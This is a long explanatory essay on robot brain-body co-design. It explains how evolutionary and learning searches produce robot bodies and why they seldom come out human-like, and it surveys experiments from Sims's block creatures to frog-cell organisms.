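# Why evolved and learned robot bodies rarely look human, and what that implies for AI

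## Designing a body as a search problem

Robot co-design is the branch of robotics in which a computer program searches for both a robot's body and the software that moves it. The program tries out pairs of the two, mostly in simulation, and keeps those that score well. An engineer building a walking robot usually designs something like a dog or a person, but a program given a stock of parts and a score for distance travelled may produce something with three limbs and no obvious front. The idea goes back to the virtual creatures, built from blocks, that Karl Sims evolved in 1994.

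Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, observe that legged robots have largely settled into two-legged and four-legged designs over the past decade. They attribute this to designers' intuition, experience and bias, and find it unsurprising that the machines resemble "the engineers themselves (humanoids) or their pets (robot dogs)". They instead build robots from one kind of part, a motorised ball with a rod on either side, which carries its own battery and electronics and can roll or jump alone. Each of these "legs" has 18 docking points where it can be bolted to others. The bodies their program picked include a four-part one that moves like a four-legged animal that has lost a front leg.

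### The ingredients

A very small example contains everything such a search needs. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (Mertan and Cheney, 2025) uses flat, soft robots built on a three-by-three grid. Each cell is either empty or holds a block, which is rigid, soft, or a muscle that stretches horizontally or vertically. A robot's body, or morphology, is its physical design: its parts, their sizes and materials, and how they join. Here, it is one way of filling the nine cells.

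The controller is the program that turns sensor readings into movements of a given body. Mertan and Cheney use a small neural network with 1,417 adjustable numbers. It takes in the positions of the blocks' corners and the velocity of the whole robot, and every fifth time step it sets how far each muscle block should expand or contract.

The design space is the set of bodies a given search can describe. Nine cells with five options each can be filled in 1,953,125 ways, and Mertan and Cheney count 1,305,840 distinct viable bodies among them, each with at least three muscle blocks. The number grows very fast with size. The five-by-five grid that Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) use for similar robots in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* allows more than 10^17 bodies. Two of Yu and colleagues' modular legs fit together in 435 ways, and five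 fit together in on the order of a hundred billion ways.

A design space also limits which bodies a search can find. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than a hundred recent studies, uses the example of a simulated walker with two legs of two segments each. Eight numbers, the width and height of each segment, describe every body in that space, so no search through it can produce a walker with three legs.

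The encoding is the set of rules that translates the stored description into a body. Researchers often use biologists' terms, calling the stored description the genotype and the finished body the phenotype. A direct encoding lists the body part by part. Yu and colleagues store each connection between two legs as four whole numbers (which leg to attach to, which dock on it, which dock on the new leg, and at what angle), so a body of five legs, which has four connections, takes sixteen numbers. They then train a neural network to compress those sixteen numbers into eight, so that small changes to the eight tend to produce similar bodies. An indirect encoding stores a recipe, such as a set of growth rules, and runs it to produce the body. The genotype of Sims's creatures was a graph whose nodes became box-shaped limbs and whose links became the joints between them. The choice of encoding strongly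 affects the results because it determines which bodies the search can easily find.

The objective, or fitness, is the number the search maximizes. In the three-by-three case, it measures progress towards a target on flat ground, minus a small penalty for each time step. A robot that never moves scores −5, one that reaches the target just as time runs out scores about +1, and one that arrives sooner scores more.

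All of this runs in a simulator, a program that calculates how a body would move under given forces, because building thousands of candidate robots would be too expensive. Mertan and Cheney use Evolution Gym, which treats each block as four point masses held together by six springs. Wang and colleagues list more than thirty suitable simulators from the past decade. Simulation leaves a reality gap, a difference between how a design performs in the simulator and how it performs once built.

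### One search inside another

A body does nothing by itself. To find out whether a design walks well, one has to make it walk, and that takes a controller suited to it. The usual way to state the problem therefore has two levels. Write m for a body, π for a controller, and J(m, π) for the score that the pair earns on the task. Then:

F(m) = J(m, π_m), where π_m is the controller that maximises J(m, π) for that body,

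and the search looks for the body m in the design space with the largest F(m). The inner search finds π_m with the body held still. The outer search moves from body to body and compares their values of F. Both levels use the same score J, so a body counts as good exactly to the extent that its best controller can earn points with it.

The outer search is most often an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly generates bodies, tests them, selects the best and varies those. In a typical example, Song and colleagues start with 25 randomly filled grids, train and score a controller for each, and rank the bodies. The best survive, and copies of them with random changes to a few blocks replace the rest. The share that survives each round falls from 60 per cent at the beginning to 8 per cent by the end, so the search ranges widely early on and concentrates later. It stops after testing 1,000 bodies.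 Some versions also combine pieces of two parents, as sexual reproduction does. The algorithm doesn't need a theory of walking or a reason why a particular change should help.

The inner search usually uses reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to collect more reward, a number that is higher when the robot does what the designers want. The controller, usually a neural network, begins with arbitrary settings. At each time step it receives sensor readings and issues movement commands, and the simulator returns the resulting state and a reward. After a batch of trials, the algorithm adjusts the network so that commands that led to more reward become more likely. Researchers call one round of trials and adjustment an iteration. The outer loop then uses the trained controller's total reward over a trial as the body's fitness. Yu and colleagues train each candidate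 body's controller for a million time steps, in trials of up to 1,000 steps that end early if the robot falls over.

The nesting requires a lot of computation. If each of 1,000 bodies gets 3,000 iterations, the most that Song and colleagues allow, a single evolutionary run takes three million iterations. Much of the research in this field is about reducing that computation.

### Why a body's score depends on its training

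In the formula, π_m is the best possible controller for body m, but in practice it is whatever controller training had reached when it stopped. This affects which bodies the search selects, because a body that is easier to control can score higher than one that would eventually perform better.

Song and colleagues make the difference precise. They describe the score of a body after C iterations of training as

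J = A × tanh(α × C / S),

plus some noise. Here A is the ceiling that the body could reach with full training, α is the speed at which its controller approaches that ceiling, and S is the number of iterations after which training has little more to give (they set it at 3,000). The function tanh climbs steeply from zero and then flattens out just below one. Take two bodies with invented values: the first has a ceiling of 5 and a speed of 6, the second a ceiling of 8 and a speed of 2. After 500 iterations the first leads by 3.8 to 2.6. After 1,000 it is still slightly ahead, 4.8 to 4.7. After 3,000 it has 5.0 and its rival 7.7.

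Song and colleagues plot the scores of two soft robots trained to carry a box. One leads at 1,000 training iterations but then levels off, while the other goes on to score substantially higher. Selecting between them at 1,000 iterations, a common setting in earlier work, would favour the wrong body. When a researcher reports that a search found "the best" body, it is therefore the best for a particular training budget. Longer training is the obvious remedy, but it takes more computation.

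The quality of the training matters as well as its length. To save time, many searches let a changed body inherit its parent's controller instead of training one from scratch. But that controller suits the old body. If one soft block is replaced with a muscle, the old commands may tip the robot over. The new body then scores badly on its first test, and the search may discard it before any controller has adapted to it. Mertan and Cheney call this problem fragile co-adaptation, and argue that it leads searches to undervalue new bodies systematically.

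Training every controller from scratch avoids that problem, but it does not guarantee finding π_m either. Training can settle on a mediocre way of moving that no small adjustment improves. Mertan and Cheney found that for two of their five best bodies, training from scratch was unlikely to match a controller developed across a series of different bodies. A measured F(m) is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the body can do.

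TAME, a method Wang and colleagues point to, evaluates a robot body without training a controller for it. It sends random commands to the body and measures how varied and how predictable the resulting movements are. This takes much less computation than training a controller, but it estimates the body's general capacity to act, not how well it would do a given job. *Neural Approaches to Co-Optimization in Robotics*, a 2022 thesis, holds that training a controller for each design is the only way to judge it, which is nearly right when the goal is a task score.

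### Other arrangements of the search

Wang and colleagues find that the nested, two-level arrangement is the most widely used. It need not involve evolution. Yu and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation for the outer search. A statistical model predicts the scores of untried bodies from the scores of tried ones, and the program then trains a body that is expected to improve on those already tried. This avoids many training runs, which is useful when each run is slow.

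Single-level methods adjust body and controller together instead of nesting one search inside the other. In *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025), the optimiser updates the dimensions of the body and the settings of the controller as one long list of numbers. *BodyGen* (2025) treats design as a kind of action, so the learned policy's actions alter the body during a design stage and move it during a control stage. A differentiable simulator can calculate how the score would respond to a slight change in any quantity, which lets the program adjust thousands of body dimensions at once in the direction that improves the score. Such simulators still handle soft materials and contact with the ground imperfectly.

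According to *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a drawback of single-level methods is that they typically treat the controller as fixed when they change the body. They therefore adapt the body to the current controller, even though the controller is about to change in response. The paper's method takes that expected response into account when changing the body.

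Generative methods first train a model to produce plausible bodies, then search among its outputs. Newer ones use a large language model to propose or edit designs, which draws on what the model has learned about engineering, but the results may not be physically possible. Open-ended methods change the terrain along with the robots, so a population that has mastered one landscape faces a harder one. Most of these methods still score a body by how well it performs a task.

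### What the score contains

The usual ingredients of that judgement are few. Wang and colleagues name speed, energy efficiency, accuracy in handling objects and completion of the task. For walking, Yu and colleagues reward stable, energy-efficient movement and subtract points for fast or jerky joints, for the total amount of joint motion, and for falling over. Put schematically, a typical objective for a walking robot reads:

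J = forward progress − a × energy used − b × joint motion − c × falls,

where the designers choose the weights a, b and c. Some searches add a penalty for manufacturing cost, or a bonus for differing from bodies already found.

No term in this sum rewards a human shape or any other appearance. Two bodies that travel equally far on equal energy, with equally calm joints and no falls, receive the same score whatever they look like. People do co-design humanoid robots, but their human likeness comes from the design space. For every humanoid robot in the tables of the survey by Wang and colleagues, the layout of the skeleton is fixed in advance, and the search adjusts only such things as lengths.

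Appearance can be the objective of the search. *Virtual Creature Morphology* (Lai, Leymarie and colleagues, 2021) describes two early programs that worked this way. In Richard Dawkins's *Watchmaker* (1986), the user picked one of a set of branching figures on the screen, and the program bred the next set from it by changing one of its nine genes by a single step. The artist William Latham and the programmer Stephen Todd built *Mutator* on the same principle and used it to make organic-looking sculptural forms. The user's choices guided the search, as a distance score does in robotics, and the forms drifted towards what the user liked. When a distance score guides the search, appearance can still change as a side effect of other terms in the objective. For example, a penalty for falling may favour a wide stance, and a penalty for energy use may favour fewer moving parts.

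## What it means to call an optimised body arbitrary

Calling a body that comes out of such a search arbitrary can mean at least four different things. It can mean that appearance does not count toward the score, or that the objective does not settle on one body because many different bodies score almost equally well. It can also mean that certain parts of the body have no function and survive by chance, or that observers, including experts, cannot see why the body works. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a body could be the only one that does its job and still baffle everyone who looks at it. Researchers can check each claim, but each needs its own experiment.

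Objects simpler than robots make the differences easier to see. In *EvoCAD*, Funes, Lapat and Pollack describe a program that evolves Lego structures. It stores each structure as a tree, in which every brick has a size, a position relative to the brick it attaches to, and a list of bricks attached to it. Mutation resizes or moves a brick, and recombination swaps branches between two parents. The simulator treats the bricks as rigid and each joint as a hinge that resists twisting up to a limit. A structure stands if the simulator can distribute the forces so that no joint exceeds its limit. With different objectives, the program produced bridges, cranes and tables, which the researchers then built. None of these has a controller, so F(m) depends only on the body and not on how long a controller was trained.

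### No credit for appearance

The obvious way to find out whether an objective rewards appearance is to read it. That isn't quite enough, because a term can favour a look indirectly. A better test is to add an appearance term and run the search again:

F′(m) = F(m) + λ × A(m),

where A(m) rates how the body looks (a panel of people could supply the rating, or a simple measure of symmetry) and λ is a small weight. If the new bodies look different and F barely drops, the original objective was not what produced the old look. If the look stays the same even as λ grows, either good performance depends on it or the search cannot reach a good body that looks otherwise.

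In his doctoral thesis, *Evolution of Complexity in Real-World Domains*, Funes (2001) did something close to this with Lego cranes, although he rewarded economy rather than beauty. Several evolved cranes tied at a raw score of 24. When Funes added a small bonus for using fewer bricks, the cleanest of them won. Before that, nothing in the objective had distinguished a tidy crane from a cluttered one.

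People can also apply the appearance term by hand after the search has finished. In a sample session with *EvoCAD*, a user placed two supports and nine loads of 25 grams each on the screen, and the program returned a structure that met every requirement. Funes and colleagues concede that "it looks a bit hairy". After the user made cosmetic corrections, the structure was ready to be built in real bricks and tested with a 250-gram load. The session suggests that some of the hairiness was not essential, but it cannot show that the corrections left the structure as strong, because Funes and colleagues report no comparison of its strength before and after.

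### Many bodies with nearly the same score

The claim that an objective leaves the body open needs a definition of "almost equally well". Let M be the design space and F* the highest value that F reaches anywhere in it. For a chosen margin ε, the near-optimal set is

N(ε) = { m in M : F(m) ≥ F* − ε },

that is, every body whose score lies within ε of the best. With ε at zero, only exact ties qualify. The objective leaves the body open to the extent that N(ε) contains bodies that differ in ways people would notice. The size of the set doesn't settle this, since a million bodies that differ only by a millimetre in the length of one shin are for most purposes one body.

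Two reasonable choices for the margin are the noise in the measurements and the smallest difference in performance that a user of the robot would care about. The near-optimal set also depends on the task, the design space and the training budget. With a margin of 0.2, both invented bodies from the previous section belong to the set after 1,000 training iterations, but only one does after 3,000.

In a large design space nobody knows F*, so researchers must use the best score found so far instead. If that score is too low, so is the threshold, and the set includes bodies that are not near the best. A weak search can therefore make an objective seem to allow a wider range of near-optimal bodies than it does.

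The test for openness is to repeat the search from new random starts. If the runs end in visibly different bodies with similar scores, the objective left the choice open. If they end in different bodies with very different scores, some of the runs simply got stuck. A result that recurs in every run is harder to interpret. The objective may demand that body, or the encoding may steer every run towards it, and one has to change the encoding to find out which. (Searches for robot bodies do often repeat themselves, for both reasons.)

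One example is the radio antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which consisted of three small satellites. *An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* lists an awkward combination of requirements. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit in a cylinder 15.24 centimetres high and wide, and send and receive adequately over a broad range of directions. It also had to keep reflected signal below one limit at the transmitting frequency and below another at the receiving frequency.

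The engineers used two evolutionary algorithms with different encodings, one that allowed the antenna's wire arms to branch and one that did not. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008), in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, report that they built and tested the best antenna from each, and that the two performed very similarly. Both were also comparable to the helix that the mission's contractor had designed by conventional methods. So at least three distinct designs lay within a modest margin of one another. This is partly because most of the requirements were thresholds, which allow a generous margin by accepting any antenna that clears them.

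The engineers decided in advance, from past experience with wire antennas, that the evolved antennas would have four identical arms, each turned 90 degrees from its neighbours. Every run of either algorithm would therefore have produced that symmetry. Someone who saw only the finished antennas might conclude that physics required the symmetry, when the engineers had chosen it.

Which designs are near-optimal also depends on the requirements. ST5's requirements changed while the first antennas were undergoing flight-qualification tests. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary of the work, the engineers needed only minimal changes to their algorithms in response. The method carried over to the new requirements, but an antenna that was near-optimal under the old ones was not guaranteed to remain so.

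### Parts that do no work

An evolved body can carry parts that contribute nothing. For example, a mutation adds a brick that neither helps nor hurts, and the body is selected for some other reason. Unless the objective penalises material, weight or energy use, nothing then removes the brick.

We can test whether a part is arbitrary by removing it and measuring the body's performance again. Inspection is a poor substitute because useful and useless oddities look much alike, as Funes's cranes show. The crane that won the premium for using fewer bricks still has a tall vertical column that looks like a leftover, but Funes explains that it is needed to counterbalance the load that will hang from the crane's tip. Someone judging by eye might well have removed the column and spoiled the crane. Other cranes used more bricks to reach the same raw score of 24, so a crane can reach that score without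 all their material.

The test needs more care with a robot. The co-adaptation that Mertan and Cheney describe is fragile, so the researcher has to retrain the controller after removing a part and before measuring the score. Redundancy can also mislead the researcher. If two parts can each do the same job, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither does anything.

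A simulator test can show that a body part has no function only for the task and terrain tested. A tail that does nothing on a flat floor may prevent a fall on a slope.

### Bodies that people cannot explain

The remaining claim, about the observer, could be tested by showing experts a mixture of bodies from early and late in a search, asking them to predict how each will score, and comparing their predictions with the measurements. If they do no better than chance, the bodies are opaque to them. The experts should also predict scores for some conventional designs, since they may be poor judges of those as well.

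A well-known exchange about this claim began with a Lego bridge that Funes and Jordan Pollack had evolved. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, Ronald and Sipper print a picture of the bridge and suggest that few readers would entrust their bodies to it. They acknowledge that the bridge is structurally stable but are troubled that it has no recognisable pillars, arches, frames, stays or cables. It therefore fails what they call "trust-by-familiarity", the quick check that people make before they eat an unknown food or board a new type of aeroplane. They call the resulting fear irrational, but add that such reactions rest on real criteria, because people have good reason to be wary of a method whose theory they do not understand.

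The complaint about looks rests on an argument about explanation. An engineer describes a system with one vocabulary for its components and their interactions, and another for what the finished system does. In classical engineering, theory connects the two. A civil engineer who lays out a motel can work out from the plans what it will cost and whether it fits the plot, and does not expect to be surprised. With evolved designs and neural networks, the engineer knows every component but still cannot say why the whole behaves as it does. Ronald and Sipper distinguish two degrees of surprise. An engineer who uses a neural network expects it to work without being able to explain it fully, which they call "unsurprising surprise". "Surprising surprise" leaves the observer wholly taken aback, and they argue that it is nearly always bad news in engineering. They put the evolved bridge in this second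 class.

Their invented example of a face scanner shows why the missing explanation matters. The scanner recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3 per cent on its first day at the entrance to a city hall. Its designer eventually traces the failure to a change in the lighting, but cannot say what went wrong among the network's neurons and connections, and can only retrain the network on site. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, make the same point with an imaginary robot evolved to collect litter. It picks up 72 per cent of the litter it finds, which delights the client and amazes the designer. If the client wants it to work in another building, the designer has to evolve it again.

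Funes takes the complaint as encouragement. In *Surprise in Design*, a section of his thesis, he argues that evolved structures look alien because physics constrains them but the design rules people invented constrain them much less, so the search finds designs that engineers would not reach by habit. He believes that a useful invention enters the culture however odd it looks at first. An aeroplane seems at first glance incapable of flight, yet people now trust their lives to it. He suggests that they may one day walk across bridges designed by artificial evolution.

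The two sides are partly talking about different things. Funes has a good answer to the complaint about familiarity, because people can get used to unfamiliar designs. His answer is weaker on the complaint about explanation. People did get used to aeroplanes, but aeroplanes also had a theory of flight, test programmes and, in time, a safety record. If evolved bridges spread without anything comparable, the public might come to trust them before it had good reason to.

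Ronald and Sipper think evolved designs can become trustworthy through extremely rigorous testing, which would make up for the missing theory. They also note that users can perfectly understand some results found by random search. If a search finds a way to pack products on a pallet, for example, anyone can see that everything fits. The Lego bridge is arguably a similar case. Its shape is strange, but whether it will stand depends on the load on each joint, which the simulator calculates exactly. It may therefore be possible to verify a structure that no one would have thought of.

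A walking robot is harder to verify in this way, because its performance depends on a learned controller and on thousands of brief contacts with the ground. The litter-collecting robot is the closer comparison, and for such machines the demand for testing is a stronger argument than the appeal to familiarity. The ST5 antenna was approved for flight after testing, and three copies flew on the mission between 22 March and 30 June 2006. According to Lohn and colleagues, they were the first evolved hardware in space. This is a small success for Funes's prediction, but the antenna was accepted because of its measured performance, not because the public got used to its shape.

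This exchange does not settle how opaque evolved bodies are in general. Ronald and Sipper rely on one photograph and several imagined cases, and Funes relies on an analogy. Neither side measured how often experts' predictions were right.

### From arbitrary bodies to unlikely human ones

The claims about arbitrariness matter here because they seem to support a further conclusion, that a search for a good body is unlikely to return a human one. By a human-like form is meant an upright trunk on two walking legs, with two free arms and a head on top. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

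1. The search favours only what the objective scores.
2. The objective does not score human likeness, and nothing that it does score requires human likeness.
3. Human-like bodies make up a small share of the good bodies that the search can reach.
4. So a human-like result is unlikely.

The score gives no credit for appearance, which supports only the first half of premise 2. An objective that doesn't reward a particular look can still force one, as with fish and submarines, which both end up streamlined.

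Openness bears on the other half of premise 2. If the near-optimal set contains bodies that are not human-like, the task does not require a human form. Openness also matters to premise 3, because a share of the good bodies is only meaningful if there are several of them. But openness cannot establish premise 3, because a near-optimal set could contain ten thousand visibly different bodies that are all upright bipeds with arms and a head.

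Idle parts bear on premise 1 because the search kept them even though they did not improve the score. If an idle part arose by pure chance, premise 1 can still be true, since the next run will probably leave a different useless part somewhere else. But if the encoding produces the same useless feature run after run, something other than the objective is favouring it, and premise 1 is false. An inductive bias is any feature of a search, other than the objective, that makes some results more likely than others. Every practical search has one, so premise 1 is never strictly true. The argument requires only the weaker claim that nothing in the search besides the objective strongly favours human-like bodies.

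Opacity supports none of the premises, because whether experts can explain a body has no bearing on how many good bodies exist or how many of them look human. Evidence about the share of good bodies that look human takes work to collect, and it would be a mistake to substitute the vivid strangeness of an evolved bridge or robot for it.

### A calculation with invented numbers

An example shows how much each premise contributes. All the figures in it are made up. Let w(m) stand for how easily the search reaches body m compared with other good bodies. If the search always ends somewhere in the near-optimal set, then

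chance of a human-like result = (sum of w over the human-like bodies in N) / (sum of w over all bodies in N).

Suppose the set holds 10,000 bodies, of which 20 are human-like. If the search reaches every body equally easily, every w is 1 and the chance of a human-like body is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 per cent.

Now suppose that 500 of the 10,000 are symmetric, including all 20 human-like ones, and that the encoding makes each symmetric body 50 times easier to reach. Such a bias is plausible because an encoding that describes one side of the body and mirrors it will readily produce symmetric bodies. The symmetric bodies have a combined weight of 500 × 50 = 25,000, and the other 9,500 still count once each, for a total of 34,500. The human-like bodies account for 20 × 50 = 1,000 of that, so the chance of reaching one is about 2.9 per cent. That is more than fourteen times the earlier chance, although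 the objective, the task and the set of good bodies have not changed.

A preference for symmetry would still leave human-like bodies unlikely, however. Even if the encoding ruled out asymmetric bodies, only 20 of the remaining 500, or 4 per cent, would be human-like. To raise the chance to one half, the encoding would have to make each human-like body about 500 times easier to reach than any other. Researchers who fix a humanoid skeleton before the search begins go further and exclude every other body.

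In a hundred independent runs, the chance of seeing at least one human-like body is about 18 per cent in the unbiased case, where the chance in each run is 0.2 per cent, and about 95 per cent in the biased case, where it is 2.9 per cent. A hundred runs without one would therefore be consistent with the unbiased case but strong evidence against the biased one.

A change of task can matter more than a bias in the encoding. Suppose the robot must now work in rooms and with tools made for people, and only 100 bodies are good at this, 15 of them human-like. If the search is equally likely to reach each good body, the chance of a human-like result is 15 per cent. That is 75 times higher than before, even though the number of good human-like bodies has fallen from 20 to 15, because far fewer other bodies are good at the new task. Premise 3 can thus hold for one task and fail, or nearly fail, for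 another. It also depends on how strictly one defines the human form. Counting every body that walks on two legs would increase the human-like share, perhaps by a lot.

Finally, the calculation doesn't show what the other bodies look like. Any other type with 20 members in the original set, such as a six-legged one, has the same 0.2 per cent chance. If 9,000 of the 10,000 bodies resembled dogs, the search would usually return a familiar shape, though almost never a human one.

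## Bodies found by artificial evolution

That calculation used invented figures and did not show what the other good bodies would look like. Experiments between 1994 and 2021 partly show this. In each, an evolutionary algorithm selected bodies by how well they performed a task.

### Creatures made of blocks

*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) presents a four-minute video of block creatures that swim, walk, jump, follow a light or compete for a green cube. Each creature's genotype is a directed graph, in which links run one way. Each node specifies a block's dimensions, the type of joint that connects it to its parent block, and how far that joint can turn. Each link specifies where on the parent's surface the new block attaches, at what angle and scale, and whether it is mirrored. To build the body, the program starts at a root node and follows the links, adding a block each time it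 reaches a node. A link can lead back to the node it came from, so a single node can produce a chain of blocks. Each node has a limit on how often such a loop can repeat.

Suppose a graph has two nodes, a body segment and a leg segment. The body node links to itself with a limit of four, and has two links to the leg node, one of them mirrored. The leg node links to itself with a limit of two. The program builds a chain of four body segments with a two-part leg on each side of every segment, which makes 4 + (4 × 2 × 2) = 20 blocks. A mutation that lengthens the leg node's block lengthens all sixteen leg parts. Raising the body's limit from four to five adds another segment with its own pair of legs. Some links take effect only at the end of a chain, so a chain can end in a tail or something like a hand.

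This encoding makes bodies with many repeated parts easy to reach, but it also allows others. One example Sims drew by hand to explain it has nodes labelled head, body and limb segment, so the design space included layouts of that general kind.

Each node also holds a small control circuit, which the program copies along with the block, so every leg in the example would have its own circuit. Some elements of a circuit sense joint angles, contact or light, others compute sums, thresholds or repeating waves, and others drive the joints. The graph described both body and controller, and mutation altered both. The program scored each body with the circuit it had inherited, without running an inner search to train a controller.

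A typical population held 300 creatures. The program tested each for perhaps ten seconds of simulated time, kept the best fifth, and replaced the other 240 with their offspring. Higher scorers had more offspring. About 40 per cent of the offspring were mutated copies of one parent, 30 per cent combined the node lists of two parents, and 30 per cent had part of one parent's graph grafted onto the other's. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations. A long run tested roughly 24,000 creatures and took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

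For swimming, Sims turned off gravity, added drag, and scored speed away from the starting point, giving extra weight to the last part of the test so that one big push would not win. For jumping, he scored the height of the creature's lowest part. For walking, meaning any movement over land, he scored horizontal speed. A tall creature could score well just by falling over, one of several exploits Sims encountered. To prevent this, he let each creature collapse, with its muscles off and no friction, before the test began. A body that needs its muscles to stay upright, as a human body does, would therefore have started the test lying on the ground.

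Many of the swimmers were simple paddlers and tail-waggers. One creature beat four similar flippers in a steady cycle. Others swam with a symmetrical pair of flippers, many flippers, or specialised sculling limbs. Several were chains of segments that wound through the water like snakes.

On land, a surprising number of simple creatures could shuffle or hobble along quite fast. Some had a lizard-like gait but walked on the corners of their blocks. Others wagged an appendage in the air, which rocked the body back and forth and moved it forward. Some pushed or pulled themselves along like inchworms, some crawled on one or more leg-like limbs, and some hopped by raising and lowering arm-like structures. Jumping produced less variety. Sims mentions no creature that walked upright on two legs.

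The population within a run tended to become uniform, but separate runs with the same objective could produce completely different ways of moving. One would expect this if the objective did not favor a particular body. It is weak evidence for that, though, because Sims showed a selection of the most successful creatures without the scores needed to compare them.

### Repeating the experiment

For several years few people tried to reproduce this work, which needed a powerful computer and a good physics simulation. Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes a version they built for ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000. It used round-ended cylinders instead of boxes and usually capped each body at four to ten parts.

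A large proportion of Taylor and Massey's swimmers were snake-like. Others pushed against the water with appendages, including two named "Breast Stroke" and "Two Legged Kicker", and some moved forward in a corkscrew motion. Some of the crawlers used the whole body to move, while others pushed it along with their limbs.

The variety in the published pictures partly reflects the researchers' taste. Taylor and Massey often inspected a run after a few generations and continued it only if interesting or unusual creatures seemed to be evolving, a criterion they admit is subjective. The resulting pictures probably exaggerate how often evolution produces strange bodies, and nobody can use them to estimate how common any particular shape is among good bodies.

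Many runs also got stuck. In an early generation, a swimmer that pushed off once, then drifted to a halt, could outscore nearly all its rivals, and its descendants would then take over the population. Small mutations rarely turned the single push into repeated strokes. Giving more weight to performance at the end of the test, as Sims had done, helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck fairly often.

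Miconi and Channon, in *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, judged by eye that these creatures did not compare well with Sims's. They ran their own version 15 times and published the scores. Their creatures were made of blocks joined by hinges, and the controllers used standard artificial neurons without the ready-made oscillators that Sims had supplied. Each run had a population of 500 and went through 500,000 rounds of breeding and testing. One run produced no useful way of moving, and another ended with only a poor one.

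The successful creatures fell into a few types. Crawlers dragged themselves forward with two symmetrical limbs. Snakes undulated along the ground. Bouncers flicked one or more joints very quickly and used the momentum to jump. In Sims's system, the encoding's loops for repeating a segment might have been enough to explain the snakes, but Miconi and Channon's encoding produced snakes without such loops.

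The runs levelled off at noticeably different scores, which Miconi and Channon connect to the different types of movement. A population usually settled on one type fairly early, then refined it for the rest of the run. So part of the variety comes from runs that got stuck with an inferior type of body, not from different types scoring equally well.

Miconi and Channon also looked for idle parts, but in the controllers rather than the bodies. They disabled neurons one at a time to find which ones affected the creature's movement. In both a crawler and a snake, the circuit in the central block played no part in the working network.

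### Robots from a printer

All of these creatures existed only in simulation. In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000), Lipson and Pollack reported machines that evolution had designed and a 3D printer had made. Their building blocks were artificial neurons, bars, and motorised rods that lengthen and shorten, with ball-and-socket joints connecting the bars and rods. The machines were selected for their ability to move.

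According to HPCwire's *Science & Engineering News* (2000), people intervened only to insert the motors into the plastic parts. The robot then needed a cable to a power supply and to the computer that ran its controller. Pollack told HPCwire that the machines had evolved ratcheting, rolling and swimming motions, which were surprising because no one had worked out how the robots should move.

The simulator limited what could evolve because it treated the robot as standing still and in balance at every instant of a movement. This assumption saves computation and works well enough for slow crawling, but Miconi and Channon point out that it rules out running and jumping. It would also have made a human stride hard to find, because a walking person's body passes through positions it could not hold if it stopped. The lack of human-like walkers in this experiment is therefore no evidence that they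 are rare among good bodies.

Taylor and Massey report that the printed robots moved much like their simulated counterparts, but that measurements differed, largely because the simulation simplified the physics. The robots had no sensors, and the team planned to add them next. Maja Matarić, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, praised the work but told HPCwire that it was not at all clear how to design and manufacture a sensor this way.

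### Designs built from frog cells

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020), replaced plastic with living tissue. Their simulated designs were made of small blocks that represented either passive skin or contracting heart muscle. A genome determined where the blocks went and which kind each one was. The team scored each design by its distance from its starting point after ten seconds, with the muscle contracting twice a second. They ran the evolution 100 times from different random populations and took the best design from each run.

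They could not reproduce their first designs in tissue. The simulation was set on land and let evolution fine-tune the muscles' timing, so the designs bounded along, touching the ground for an average of only 52.7 per cent of each gait cycle. Real clumps of frog cells sink, and they always kept part of their undersides on the dish. The team therefore moved the simulation under water and gave each muscle block a random timing, which all the design's descendants kept. The new designs touched the ground 93.3 per cent of the time.

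Randomising the muscles also meant that evolution could improve a design only by changing its shape and the placement of its muscle, not by coordinating its contractions. A design's score therefore depended almost entirely on its body, and evolution produced bodies whose form turned disorderly twitching into movement in a consistent direction.

The team then used two filters to choose which designs to build. The robustness filter ranked the designs by how well they performed when the timing of their muscles was disturbed further. The build filter then removed designs from that ranking that the team could not make. Growing tissue tends to close small gaps, and in preliminary trials a notch had to be at least 100 micrometres wide, about 12 per cent of the body's length, to survive. The build filter also removed designs that were more than half muscle, because muscle uses a lot of energy and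 the team wanted to leave room for other kinds of cell in future.

To build a design, the team took stem cells from embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*, let them gather into a ball, and sculpted it by hand with fine forceps and a heated wire 13 micrometres thick. They then added a layer of cells that develop into heart muscle. The resulting lump of tissue was less than a millimetre long, had no nervous system, and could move about in water for days or weeks without added food. To compare it with their simulation, the team suppressed the tiny beating hairs that such tissue normally grows, because the simulation did not include them.

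The most careful comparison between simulation and reality covers a single design. Kriegman and colleagues built six copies of it and recorded 27 trials of ten minutes each. The copies moved in the predicted direction more consistently than chance would explain (p < 0.01). When the team turned the design upside down, it travelled significantly less far both in simulation and in the dish, so the movement depended on the body's shape and the position of its muscle, not merely on having muscle that twitched. This is good evidence that one design's direction of travel carried over from simulation, but it doesn't show that the organisms matched the predicted speed, and a hand-carved body only approximates the plan.

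Kriegman and colleagues write that, above the level of the cell, these bodies bear little resemblance to existing organs or organisms. Some of the simulated ones had a hole through the middle that reduced drag, and in a later round of simulations the team used it as a pouch for carrying objects. A body without joints or nerves was never likely to walk upright, so the experiment has little bearing on how rare human-like bodies are. It does show that a body that has to be built must meet extra conditions. In this case, the shape had to tolerate badly timed muscles and have no narrow gaps.

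### Soft robots against hand-made designs

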